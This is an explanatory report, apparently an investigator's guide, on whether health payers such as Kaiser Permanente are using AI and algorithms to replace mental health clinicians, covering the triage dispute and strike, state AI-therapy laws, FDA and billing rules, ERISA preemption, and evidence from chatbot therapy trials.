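In a message to its clinicians two days before they went on strike, Kaiser Permanente (2026) called the union's claim that it intends to replace them with AI "categorically untrue". It reported that it had increased the number of its licensed mental health clinicians in Northern California by 25% in five years, had doubled its mental health workforce in ten years, and had never made a reduction in force among these clinicians in the region. It said that AI does not replace human assessment or make care decisions. It also objected that the union was treating layoff language that had been in its contracts for decades as evidence of a plan.

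A Kaiser spokesperson told CalMatters that licensed professionals still make clinical decisions, and that the e-visit uses no AI to diagnose patients or judge whether care is medically necessary (*Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients*, 2026). Kaiser calls the e-visit "an additional path to getting care", and every screen shows a phone number for reaching a live person. Kaiser also says its clerical staff know how to escalate an emergency. According to KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*, Kaiser says it has spent more than $2 billion since 2020 expanding mental health facilities and networks, and now consistently meets California's rules on timely access.

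The staffing figures are good evidence against the broad claim that Kaiser is replacing its therapists. They are also compatible with the shrinking triage team, because triage clinicians who move to other duties stay on the payroll. Moving triage staff into treatment might help patients. For every 1,000 people who complete an e-visit instead of a 10- to 15-minute call with a clinician, Kaiser frees between 167 and 250 clinician hours, enough for roughly that many therapy sessions. A regulator would want to know whether Kaiser used those hours for therapy.

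The statements about AI do not address the complaint, which is mainly about an algorithm. An e-visit that adds up scores and applies a threshold might use nothing Kaiser would call AI and still make the decision a clinician used to make. The California law the union cites covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so the distinction may not help Kaiser much there. The live person on the phone may also be one of the unlicensed operators who, the union says, now receive calls to local clinics.

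Kaiser agrees that it has an online screening tool for anxiety and depression and that clerical staff book appointments. Named clinicians have described losing triage work, and Kaiser has not contradicted them in its published statements. The evidence for the instant recommendations comes from the union's screenshots. The claims that the new system breaks the law, that it has made patients sicker, and that Kaiser wants to replace therapists are allegations.

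Marcucci-Morris says the patients she now sees, about two weeks after triage, have markedly more severe symptoms. She is well placed to notice this, but she sees only the patients the system sends her. Kaiser could test her claim by comparing how many patients clinicians move to more urgent care at the first appointment now with how many they moved before 2023.

### The strike, the hearing and the contract

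The union filed an unfair labor practice charge, arguing that Kaiser had overhauled triage without bargaining over it. On March 18, 2026, its 2,400 members went on strike for a day. Newsday reported that more than 23,000 Kaiser nurses joined them, and that Kaiser did not use AI for therapy at the time. The union feared that the technology would become good enough to tempt Kaiser to do so.

Much of the contract dispute is about one sentence from the 2025 contract for Kaiser's Southern California therapists, which states that the intention of new technology, including AI, "is not to replace but to assist" them. NUHW says that Kaiser refused the same words in Northern California and that, when asked whether this foreshadowed layoffs, managers replied that they wanted "flexibility". The sentence would be a modest protection, because an employer could sincerely hold that intention while software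 took over one task after another.

Kaiser offered a committee instead. In June, Kaiser Permanente (2026) told staff that managers, clinicians and union representatives would sit on it and make recommendations about AI in mental health care. Such a committee could not stop a deployment. The union rejected the idea, and both sides agreed to mediation. Kaiser Permanente's *NUHW bargaining next steps* (2026) said that the committee would follow an agreement with another group of unions, which the MIT Sloan School of Management had called a "landmark". That praise is not wholly independent, because Kochan (2026) co-wrote the MIT report and had presented a framework for involving workers in AI decisions to the union leaders and a joint committee with management in 2024.

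On July 20 the union sent its complaint about the e-visit to California's Department of Managed Health Care and the US Department of Labor, asking for an order to stop and for heavier fines. The state department confirmed that it was investigating and said that no union had previously filed a complaint against a health plan over algorithms and AI in behavioral health care. Kaiser had already agreed to pay more than $231 million since 2023 in settlements over access to that care.

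The next day the San Francisco Board of Supervisors held a hearing, which Kaiser declined to attend. Together with the school district and other public employers, the city paid Kaiser $508 million in premiums last year for more than 39,000 employees and retirees, or about $13,000 each. On September 1 the supervisors voted unanimously for a resolution against Kaiser's contract demands. KALW's *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser’s use of AI in mental health* (2026) lists three demands: outsourcing care, excluding therapists from clinical decisions, and referring more patients to AI-based therapy platforms. These are the critics' descriptions, and Kaiser repeated to KALW that it does not use AI to replace licensed clinicians.

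The resolution does not bind Kaiser. A large employer could achieve more by writing conditions into its next contract with the insurer. For example, the contract could require that a licensed clinician speak to any member who asks for mental health care and that the insurer report how often this happens.

The latest report, from early September, is Becker's Behavioral Health's *San Francisco urges Kaiser to drop behavioral health demands*. It says that four days of mediation in August produced no agreement and that the two sides had set no new dates. The clinicians' contract had expired a year before.

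### Routes that are harder to see

A written AI-first requirement is easy to find because the plan has to tell members and claims staff about it. An unwritten one can work almost as well. A booking page might show the chatbot as a large button and the clinic's telephone number in small print, or offer a therapist only after the member has declined the software twice. Investigators should ask for every version of the page, with dates, then measure what share of members seeking a therapist used software first and how many weeks they waited for their first human appointment. If the share jumped after a redesign and the wait rose too, the plan has something close to a requirement. Kaiser's e-visit is a borderline case. It offered its lowest scorer apps and classes and mentioned the clinic as an alternative, but that member could still call.

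A plan can use price to steer members toward a chatbot without any formal rule. If it pays the vendor a flat fee for every member, it gains nothing by charging for the chatbot, so it will tend to offer it free. With a $30 copayment, ten therapy sessions cost the member $300. Members who have not met their deductible would pay the whole fee, which is $1,100 for ten sessions in the invented plan. Many would choose the chatbot, and they would have no denial letter and no reason to complain. A free service often helps people who could not have afforded therapy anyway, so a price gap alone is weak evidence that the plan is replacing clinicians. The gap is more suspicious if the therapy copayment rose in the year the free service arrived.

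Payers can also cut clinicians' time with patients without reducing the number of patients in therapy. If a patient moves from a 60-minute session every week to a 30-minute session every two weeks, with a chatbot in between, the clinician's time falls by 75%, but the plan can truthfully report that the patient is still in therapy. Therapists bill separate codes for sessions of about 30, 45 and 60 minutes, so an auditor can detect the change in claims by comparing the mix of codes and the gap between sessions before and after the AI service began. Where clinicians are on salary, an auditor can use their appointment schedules instead.

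Payers can cut clinicians' time for many reasons, so an investigator who finds shorter sessions still has to establish that software took over the work. Two disputes at Kaiser, for example, don't involve AI. A psychiatrist there told Newsday that managers wanted to cut the time for writing notes and answering patients' messages, while Kaiser says its proposal keeps that time under an updated definition. The Los Angeles Times' *Kaiser accused of violations months after state fine on mental healthcare* (2024) covered a union complaint that regular "clinical care reviews" were improperly ending patients' therapy, and that Kaiser did not impose them on other outpatient care.

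John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, expects a "hybrid" model in which therapists treat patients and AI helps with homework and practice between sessions. The software would be the same whether it supported the therapist or replaced part of the therapy, so the only way to tell the difference is to measure how many hours of human care patients receive.

If a payer counted software as network capacity, the evidence would be in its filings to regulators. An auditor can start by removing every entry without a licensed person behind it, then recalculating the provider numbers and waiting times. Waiting times need particular care because they depend on which event counts as the end of the wait. If a plan treated an instant e-visit as the patient's first appointment, its average wait could fall almost to zero without any added therapists. The union does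 not accuse Kaiser of doing this, but it is worth asking any plan that reports a sudden improvement whether it does.

Nominal supervision is the easiest route to test with arithmetic. A clinician who works 1,600 hours a year and signs off 20,000 AI sessions has less than five minutes for each, even with no other duties. Fraud investigators use the same method to find doctors who bill for more hours than there are in a day. A patient who sees the clinician's name on a message or a bill may reasonably assume that the clinician read the conversation. Access logs record whether the clinician opened it and for how long. The same logs would resolve the disagreement over who reviews Kaiser's e-visits.

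### Other payers, and England's health service

Kaiser was also evaluating AI tools from Limbic, a British company, to help members get access to care, though it told NPR that it was not using them. Limbic makes intake assistants for large health systems and a chatbot called Limbic Care, which offers patients cognitive behavioral therapy exercises at any hour. Its chief executive, Ross Harper, says the company serves patients in 13 US states. That figure is the company's own, and it doesn't show who pays or whether any clinician's work has shrunk.

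PYMNTS reports that Aetna's Care Paths tool uses AI to recommend health and wellness programs suited to a member's conditions. This steers members, so an auditor should check where the recommendations lead, but nothing indicates that the programs replace clinicians. Sun Life, which works with employers that fund their own health plans, uses AI to find members with cancer and other costly conditions and direct them to clinical trials "before high-cost claims escalate". It says that its AI and digital health tools, along with other cost controls, saved the company and those employers more than $68 million in 2025. Sun Life is open that saving money is part of the purpose, though the service has little to do with therapy.

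Two experts told NPR in the spring of 2026 that AI still rarely replaced clinicians. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association had not yet seen AI replace any jobs in mental health care, and said that most adoption was for paperwork. Torous saw little clinical use, partly because the tools were poorly tested and expensive to run. Their view can be reconciled with the case of the Walnut Creek triage team. Kaiser moved clinicians out of triage without laying them off, so a count of lost jobs would miss the change.

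There is a larger example in England. Harper says that Limbic is "deployed across 63%" of the National Health Service (NHS), the tax-funded system that provides most care in the United Kingdom. Because the NHS also runs hospitals, the figure presumably refers to the share of its mental health services or regions with a contract. The natural place for an intake assistant is NHS Talking Therapies, a public program for anxiety and depression that adults can join without seeing a doctor first. The program has long waiting lists and a fixed budget, so time saved at intake could go to treating more people, but it could also allow a service to leave posts vacant.

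Harper's percentage measures what share of NHS services have adopted the software. It doesn't measure how many patients use it or how much work clinicians still do. To find out, an English auditor would compare the number of clinician assessments, therapist posts and sessions per patient before and after each service adopted the software. If 63% is right, more than a third of services don't use it and could serve as a comparison group.

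## Checking whether the law lets AI stand in for a professional

An investigator who finds software doing a clinician's work then has to check whether the law allows it. The relevant rules are the plan's wording, state law on who may practice therapy, federal law on medical devices, and the billing codes that payers use. The plan document comes first because it is easy to obtain and can settle the question alone. It also helps to collect every description of the product that the payer and vendor have given, since they may call the same chatbot "treatment" in a sales presentation and "wellness" in a letter to a regulator.

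### The plan document

Members are entitled to what the plan document describes, so its definitions matter more than the brochure. Many plans define a "provider" as a person or facility that holds a state license and acts within its scope. Software has no license, so if a plan covers psychotherapy from a provider defined this way, a chatbot session isn't the covered benefit, however good it is. The terms "clinician" and "licensed professional" have the same effect. Looser wording, such as "behavioral health services" delivered through "programs the administrator designates", helps the payer because it could include software.

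A plan's exclusions are also worth reading, since they commonly include self-help programs and treatments the plan considers experimental. A payer that has rejected one therapy app as experimental will struggle to defend another as the standard benefit.

Members of ERISA plans can request the plan documents in writing. The administrator has 30 days to send them, after which a court can impose a penalty of up to $110 a day. Disputing the wording is harder, because many plans give the administrator discretion to interpret their terms, and courts then overturn only unreasonable interpretations. An employer can also amend the plan, though it must tell members about a material cut in covered services within 60 days of adopting it. An amendment that widens the definition of "provider" a few months before the plan introduces a chatbot is useful evidence of what the employer intended.

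A vendor may point to a law that calls it a provider. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces a California act that deems companies offering health care chatbots to be providers of health care, which brings them under the state's medical confidentiality statute. But that statute already covers other software companies in this way, and the label applies only for the purposes of that statute. The statute protects members' data and does not affect what a health plan owes them.

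### State practice law

Every state licenses therapists, and in 2025 Illinois specified how AI may be used in therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* bars any person or company from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy broadly, as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health. A professional may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations, detect emotions, or issue treatment plans that the professional hasn't approved.

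The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing. IDFPR (2025), the state's licensing department, announced that every confirmed violation would bring a fine. The act doesn't define what counts as one violation. If 2,400 members of the invented plan used an unlawful chatbot, the maximum would be $24 million if each member counted as a violation, but $10,000 if the whole contract counted as one.

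The insurer's liability is also uncertain. An insurer that puts its name on a therapy chatbot arguably offers therapy, but it could reply that its members are not "the public". An insurer that only pays a vendor is harder to hold liable. The act leaves physicians out of its definition of licensed professionals, so its limits on using AI don't seem to bind a psychiatrist, and a vendor might build a service around one. But read literally, that definition would stop psychiatrists from offering therapy at all, which legislators are very unlikely to have intended.

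Nevada's Assembly Bill 406 applies mainly to AI companies. According to Quartz (2026), it bars them from offering Nevadans chatbots built to deliver mental or behavioral health care, and it also covers public schools. The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation.

Utah allows mental health chatbots if suppliers disclose that the chatbot isn't human, protect users' health information, and don't target advertisements using what people type. According to Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health*, the attorney general can impose penalties, but a supplier has a defense if it kept the required documentation and policies, including proof that a licensed therapist helped develop and review the product. A payer in Utah should therefore ask its vendor for these documents.

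More states passed laws in 2026. The table combines the statutes above with Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026), Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) and the text of two Colorado acts. The two summaries give different effective dates for Rhode Island's law.

| State | In force from | What the law forbids | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
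| Utah | May 2025 | Concealing that a mental health chatbot is AI; targeting ads using what users type | Chatbot suppliers |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Offering AI built to deliver mental health care | AI companies, public schools |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Offering therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Any person or company |
| Vermont | June 2026 | Offering mental health services that no professional provides | Any company |
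| Tennessee | July 2026 | AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional | Developers and deployers |
| Maine | July 2026 | Offering therapy that no licensed professional delivers | Any person or company, under unfair trade law |
| Colorado (practice) | August 2026 | AI therapy conversations without a professional taking part live; marketing AI as therapy | Licensed professionals; anyone marketing AI |
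| Rhode Island | June 2026 or January 2027 | Offering therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Any person or company |
| Colorado (payment) | January 2027 | Covering or paying for psychotherapy conducted by AI | Insurers, Medicaid payers |

Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska passed narrower laws against chatbots that pose as mental health professionals. A vendor can comply by changing its wording, so these laws do little to prevent AI from replacing professionals.

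Colorado's payment law is the only one in the table aimed directly at payers. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) bars insurers from covering psychotherapy that an AI system conducts directly with a person, in plans issued or renewed from January 1, 2027. Medicaid and children's health plan payers may not pay for such services either. The Medicaid section cites the wrong paragraph for its definition of AI, but a court would probably overlook the error. The payment ban carries no penalty of its own, and because it covers only psychotherapy, a payer may try to avoid it by calling the product coaching.

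The other Colorado act, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), governs practice. Professionals may use AI for notes, mood tracking and intake questionnaires. AI may hold a therapeutic conversation only if the professional, the software and the client all take part at the same time. Reviewing the conversation afterwards doesn't meet this requirement, so one licensee can't sign off thousands of sessions.

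This act limits how licensed professionals may use AI and what companies may claim about it, so Becker's overstates the act in describing it as a prohibition on AI therapy chatbots. A company that has no therapists and never describes its chatbot as therapy may face fewer restrictions under the act than one that hires a psychologist to supervise its chatbot. Older laws against practicing without a license could still apply to the first company.

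California nearly enacted a specific rule on triage. GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) gives the text of a bill that would have barred AI from triaging or screening people for therapy without a licensed professional's review and approval. Software could have scored a standard questionnaire and passed the result to a professional, but could not have judged how urgent the case was. The bill would have settled much of the legal argument over Kaiser's triage tool. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records votes of 40 to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026.

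On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which bars health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices from letting AI independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people, or letting it direct unlicensed staff in performing one. Licensing boards can seek an injunction. The act doesn't list the reserved functions, so the next dispute will be about whether triage is one. Because the act regulates places of care, it covers an integrated system's clinics but not an ordinary insurer. Both California and Colorado define AI as a system that infers its outputs from its inputs, so a questionnaire that adds up a score may fall outside that definition.

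Pennsylvania is testing whether existing licensing law is enough to stop a chatbot from posing as a professional. In May 2026 it sued Character Technologies, whose chatbot had allegedly presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist with an invented license number. The state argues that the company itself practiced medicine without a license, and it wants a court to order the company to stop without the state having to prove that a patient was hurt. Manatt Health reported that summer that no court had yet ruled. If Pennsylvania wins, other states could take the same approach without passing a new law.

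Newsday reported that, after the state bans, some apps blocked users in those states while others changed nothing and waited for legal clarity. It also noted that many of these laws don't cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which their makers don't market for therapy.

Some states are looking for ways to let AI practice. Utah can relax its rules for individual companies, and under this power it made agreements with the prescription renewal company Doctronic in January 2026 and an AI psychiatry company in March. Its medical licensing board asked for the Doctronic pilot to be suspended, but officials refused because a physician still reviews every renewal in the first phase. Bills in Idaho and Iowa would have licensed AI systems as a new category of provider and anticipated that insurance would pay for them. Neither bill was expected to pass this year. If one did, software could count as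 the "licensed provider" that a plan document promises.

### Medical device law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle doesn't count as a device. Intended use depends largely on the maker's claims, so a chatbot marketed as treating depression needs authorization, while one marketed as supporting emotional well-being generally doesn't.

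An investigator can look the product up in the FDA's public databases. A 510(k) clearance means the agency found the product substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A De Novo authorization covers new types of low- or moderate-risk device. Vendors also advertise "FDA registration" and "breakthrough designation", but neither is permission to sell a treatment.

The FDA has authorized several therapy apps that deliver set exercises. Rejoyn, cleared in 2024, is a prescription app for adults with depression who already take antidepressants. On November 6, 2025, the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI to compose their own replies. The FDA had not authorized any such device. The agency asked the committee to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, and then harder cases, including a nonprescription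 version and one for children. Members discussed what evidence a maker should provide, how to monitor the product after launch, and how the product should respond to a suicidal user. The committee only advises, so the meeting changed no rules.

The most relevant later decision came in June 2026, when UpDoc announced clearance for a product that talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their medication doses. Manatt Health describes it as the first cleared device to use a large language model, the technology behind modern chatbots, in conversation with patients. By that account, no AI therapist that talks to patients using such a model had clearance before then. UpDoc's software must stay within limits set by the patient's clinician. Psychotherapy has no obvious equivalent of a dose range, so a therapy chatbot could not easily copy this design.

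The FDA is also piloting lighter oversight of products used in Medicare's ACCESS model. Under the pilot, called TEMPO, it can choose not to enforce some requirements while companies collect data on patients. The first participant, announced in July 2026, was a glucose program from Dexcom, but the pilot also covers behavioral health, so an AI product for depression could reach Medicare patients before the FDA has authorized it.

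FDA clearance lets a company sell a device but doesn't license the device to practice. States differ in how they treat cleared products. Vermont lets mental health professionals use a cleared product if they prescribe or recommend it and review the care, while Illinois makes no exception for them. Colorado's practice act exempts products that the FDA has cleared for delivering behavioral health interventions, but only if they don't diagnose or treat mental health disorders. Most products that need clearance do diagnose or treat these disorders, so the exemption covers very little.

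### Billing codes

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes that private insurers and Medicaid programs typically follow Medicare's codes. Since January 2025, Medicare has had three codes for digital mental health treatment. G0552 pays a practitioner for supplying the device and teaching the patient to use it, and Medicare's regional contractors set the price. G0553 pays for the first 20 minutes a month that the practitioner spends managing the treatment, and G0554 pays for each additional 20 minutes.

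The FDA must have cleared or authorized the device. The practitioner must have diagnosed the patient, must prescribe or order the device, and must use it to support a continuing plan of behavioral therapy. The monthly codes also require at least one live exchange with the patient or a caregiver. Medicare pays the practitioner, and the software company can't bill Medicare for the treatment.

None of these codes covers AI that treats a patient unsupervised. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences lists the creation of such codes as an open question. Eye care offers a precedent in billing code 92229, which covers software that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs without a doctor reading the image. That software performs one narrow test, and a clinician still orders it and treats the patient.

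Codes change every year, so an auditor should work from the fee schedule for the year of the claim. Medicare extended the mental health codes to devices for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in 2026, and CMS proposed changes to payment for "software as a medical service" for 2027.

The ACCESS model comes closer to paying for automated mental health care, because its yearly payment doesn't depend on how much time anyone spends. Private payers don't need a billing code, since they can pay a vendor a flat fee by contract. But without a code, they lose their easiest argument that the fee buys a recognized clinical service, which affects whether the fee counts as spending on care in the medical loss ratio. Coverage doesn't guarantee commercial success, either. Medicaid programs in Massachusetts and Florida covered reSET, an FDA-authorized app for substance use disorder designed to accompany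 in-person therapy, and its maker still went bankrupt.

### Rules that already require a human

Several rules require human judgment when a payer refuses care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to insurers that use AI, algorithms or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, not the software, may deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Alabama, Colorado, Georgia and Minnesota passed laws in 2026 against denials made by AI alone.

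In Medicare Advantage, a physician or other suitable professional must review a denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. CMS told plans in 2024 that an algorithm may assist but the decision must rest on the individual patient's circumstances. It later proposed more specific rules on AI but did not adopt them in its April 2025 final rule. The human review requirement predates that proposal and did not depend on it, though CMS revises its Medicare Advantage rules every year.

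Traditional Medicare now uses AI too. Under the WISeR model, private vendors have used it since January 2026 to review requests for selected services in six states, but licensed clinicians make any decision to refuse payment. Congress's audit office concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the model to Congress before starting it. CMS has also taken action against the Washington State vendor for missing the 72-hour decision deadline.

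These rules protect patients whose plan refuses a request for therapy, but they do much less for patients whose plan steers them to a chatbot, because the plan may never record a denial. An investigator can argue that offering software to a patient who asked for a therapist "modifies" the requested care under SB 1120, but the plan will answer that it made no decision about medical necessity. It helps if the patient asks for a therapist in writing and requests a written decision, because any refusal is then on record for a human to review.

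Federal regulations issued in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act also require a qualified human translator to check a machine translation if the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the text is complex or technical. The rule covers health programs that receive federal money, including many insurers. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi threw out the regulations' provisions on gender identity but left the language rules in place. Successive administrations have rewritten these regulations, so an auditor should confirm the current text.

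The translation rule clearly applies to a Spanish benefit notice or safety plan that software has translated from English. It is less clear whether the rule applies to a therapy chatbot that composes its replies in Spanish, since there is no source text to check. Oddly, therapy from a chatbot may not need the human review that a translated leaflet about therapy requires.

### Self-funded plans and federal overrides

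ERISA overrides, or preempts, state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans. It makes an exception for insurance laws, but it also forbids states to treat a self-funded plan as an insurer. Colorado's payment ban names insurers and public programs, so a self-funded employer in Denver can go on paying for AI psychotherapy. SB 1120 doesn't reach self-funded plans either. Federal law still requires these plans to consult a health care professional with suitable training when a worker appeals a claim denied on medical grounds.

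ERISA is less likely to override practice laws because they regulate whoever offers the therapy, regardless of who pays. The Supreme Court has long treated health and safety as mainly a matter for the states. In *Rutledge v. PCMA* (2020), it upheld an Arkansas law on pharmacy payments that could raise plans' costs but didn't dictate the plans' terms. ERISA is more likely to override state laws that dictate how a plan is designed. In 2023, the federal appeals court that covers Colorado ruled that ERISA overrode parts of an Oklahoma law on pharmacy networks, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

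Medicare Advantage has its own rule that overrides state laws, except those on licensing and solvency. Colorado's payment ban therefore probably doesn't apply to those plans, although a state can still discipline a therapist who treats their members.

The White House has been trying to limit state AI laws more generally. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge laws it considered too burdensome. It also told the Commerce Department to evaluate them by March 2026, but Commerce had not published its evaluation by the summer. In April the Justice Department backed a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's general law on AI discrimination, and a federal court halted enforcement. Colorado replaced that law with a much narrower one in May. The case did not involve the therapy acts, but a vendor could challenge them using xAI's claim that the state had violated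 its freedom of speech, since a therapy chatbot's only output is speech.

An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so a lasting override needs Congress or the courts. The most developed proposal in Congress, a draft released by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in June 2026, would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. It would leave in place state laws on how people use AI, such as bans on AI therapy. States have meanwhile kept legislating. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes Governor Newsom considering California's latest bills while AI executives in Washington endorsed industry self-regulation.

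### One service against the four checks

Suppose the invented plan is fully insured in Colorado and renews in January 2027. The plan document covers psychotherapy from a "licensed provider". The insurer offers a chatbot that leads members through cognitive behavioral therapy for depression, and a psychologist reads a sample of the transcripts each week. The chatbot has no FDA authorization. The vendor could sell the same software as treatment or as a wellness tool.

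| Check | Sold as treatment for depression | Sold as a wellness tool |
|---|---|---|
| Plan document | Fails, because software is not a licensed provider | Allowed as an extra, but isn't the therapy benefit |
| State law | Fails: the insurer may not cover it, and weekly review isn't live participation | Passes only if it doesn't treat a disorder and clearly disclaims being a substitute for clinical care |
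| Device law | Fails without FDA authorization | Probably needs none, if the product matches its claims |
| Billing codes | No Medicare code fits | No Medicare code fits; the insurer pays a flat fee |

The wellness version is lawful only if it carries the kind of disclaimer Rosenthal objected to, so it can't satisfy the duty to provide therapy. Changing the label isn't enough if the software still treats depression, which an investigator can show with transcripts.

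Some of the answers depend on who funds the plan and which state it is in. If the employer funded the plan directly, Colorado's payment ban would no longer apply and the employer could rewrite the definition of "provider". The psychologist would still risk losing their license, and the vendor would still need FDA authorization to sell a treatment. In Illinois, the insurer could pay without breaking a payment rule, but the vendor would be offering therapy that no licensed professional conducts.

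A version that passes all four checks would keep a clinician. In Vermont, for example, a therapist could diagnose depression, prescribe an FDA-cleared app, review the patient's progress and speak to the patient every month. Billing Medicare's first monthly code for three months requires one hour of the therapist's time, while ten ordinary sessions take seven to ten hours. A payer can therefore replace most of a clinician's work without breaking these rules, if the shorter treatment is good enough to count as the care the payer owes.

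## Judging whether an AI service is as good as the clinician it replaces

Whether software is good enough depends on what it is compared with, and vendors usually pick the easier comparison. In a typical trial, people who use a chatbot improve more than people who get nothing. That result justifies offering the chatbot to someone who has no other treatment. To justify replacing a therapist, an insurer has to show that its members do no worse with the software than with the therapist.

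Suppose depression scores fall by 3 points among people on a waiting list, by 6 among chatbot users and by 10 among therapy patients. The chatbot is 3 points better than no care and 4 points worse than therapy. The vendor can truthfully call the chatbot clinically proven, but a payer that moves therapy patients to it would make them worse off.

### The Therabot trial

*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of an AI therapist. It tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College that composes its own replies. The researchers recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms, gave 106 of them Therabot and put 104 on a waiting list. All had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The app prompted its users every day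 for four weeks, and they could use it unprompted for another four.

National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent review of the trial, reports that after four weeks, scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire had fallen by 6.1 points among Therabot users and 2.6 points among people on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) highlights a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms, but by eight weeks the waiting list had improved more than half as much as Therabot users.

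Researchers often express such gaps as an effect size, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely patients' scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. From week four to week eight, Therabot's effect fell from 0.84 to 0.79 on anxiety and from 0.82 to 0.63 on worries about weight. Users spent an average of about six hours with it and rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients rate their bond with a therapist.

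Staff read Therabot's replies after it sent them. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four users, and at the same rate the 2,400 patients who switch to software in the invented plan would need more than 600 interventions. The trial didn't test what happens when a payer buys a chatbot without the staff.

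The Therabot trial didn't assign anyone to a human therapist, so it can't show that Therabot matches one. Nicholas Jacobson, its senior author, called the results comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy", and The Public's Radio told listeners in *The artificial intelligence therapist can see you now* that trained bots could do as well as human clinicians or better. Both comparisons rely on other studies with other patients. Therabot's users had answered an online advertisement, and most had a university degree. About a quarter of the trial's participants were already getting other treatment. Participants knew whether they had the chatbot, and the trial followed them for only eight weeks.

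The researchers are more cautious about replacing clinicians. Michael Heinz, the first author, said in 2025 that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Heinz describes a chatbot that helps patients with the exercises their therapist has set.

Pooled results are weaker than Therabot's. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a November meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which generative AI reduced depression by 0.21 SD, though a stricter calculation could not rule out zero effect. The effect on anxiety was not statistically significant, and only two trials had a low risk of bias. Another meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found an effect of 0.40 on depression and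 almost none on anxiety.

Chatbots may not even help people who are waiting for a therapist. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial of Wysa among patients waiting for NHS Talking Therapies in London. Depression scores changed by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it, but the trial was far too small to settle whether Wysa helps, since it randomized 76 patients and lost 30 of them. The researchers invited 625 patients and 99 agreed to take part, so a payer shouldn't assume that people waiting for a therapist want an app in the meantime.

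### Trials that include a human

The closest thing to a direct test of replacement is a Swedish study, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026). Patients in a nine-week online course did exercises and received written feedback about once a week. A human wrote the feedback for some patients, while for others a language model drafted it and a psychologist approved it, in practice without changing a word.

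Patients in both groups improved a great deal. On a 68-point scale, the AI group finished 1.15 points worse (0.10 SD). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 3.32 points (0.30 SD), but the data were compatible with anything from an AI advantage of 3.62 points to a disadvantage of 5.91, so they couldn't conclude that AI feedback was no worse. They had stopped at 263 participants instead of 480, and only about half of those provided final scores. Among patients who did, the gap was 3.12 points, close to the 3.32-point limit. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reported that patients improved "almost equally", which fairly describes the averages but doesn't prove equivalence.

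A bigger problem for a payer is that patients who got no feedback did about as well as those who got it. If the human feedback had no measurable benefit, matching it is weak evidence that AI feedback works. Ten of the 13 people who wrote the human feedback were also psychology students in their final term. Three-quarters of the people screened rated human feedback as more credible, but participants' beliefs about the source made no detectable difference to how much they improved, which undercuts one common objection to AI.

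*AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot, trained student counselors and no treatment, with 30 young adults in each group. Neither the chatbot nor the counselors did significantly better than no treatment in the main analysis. Participants rated the chatbot less helpful than the counselors, even though the researchers had told both groups they were talking to AI. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old when the trial took place in 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

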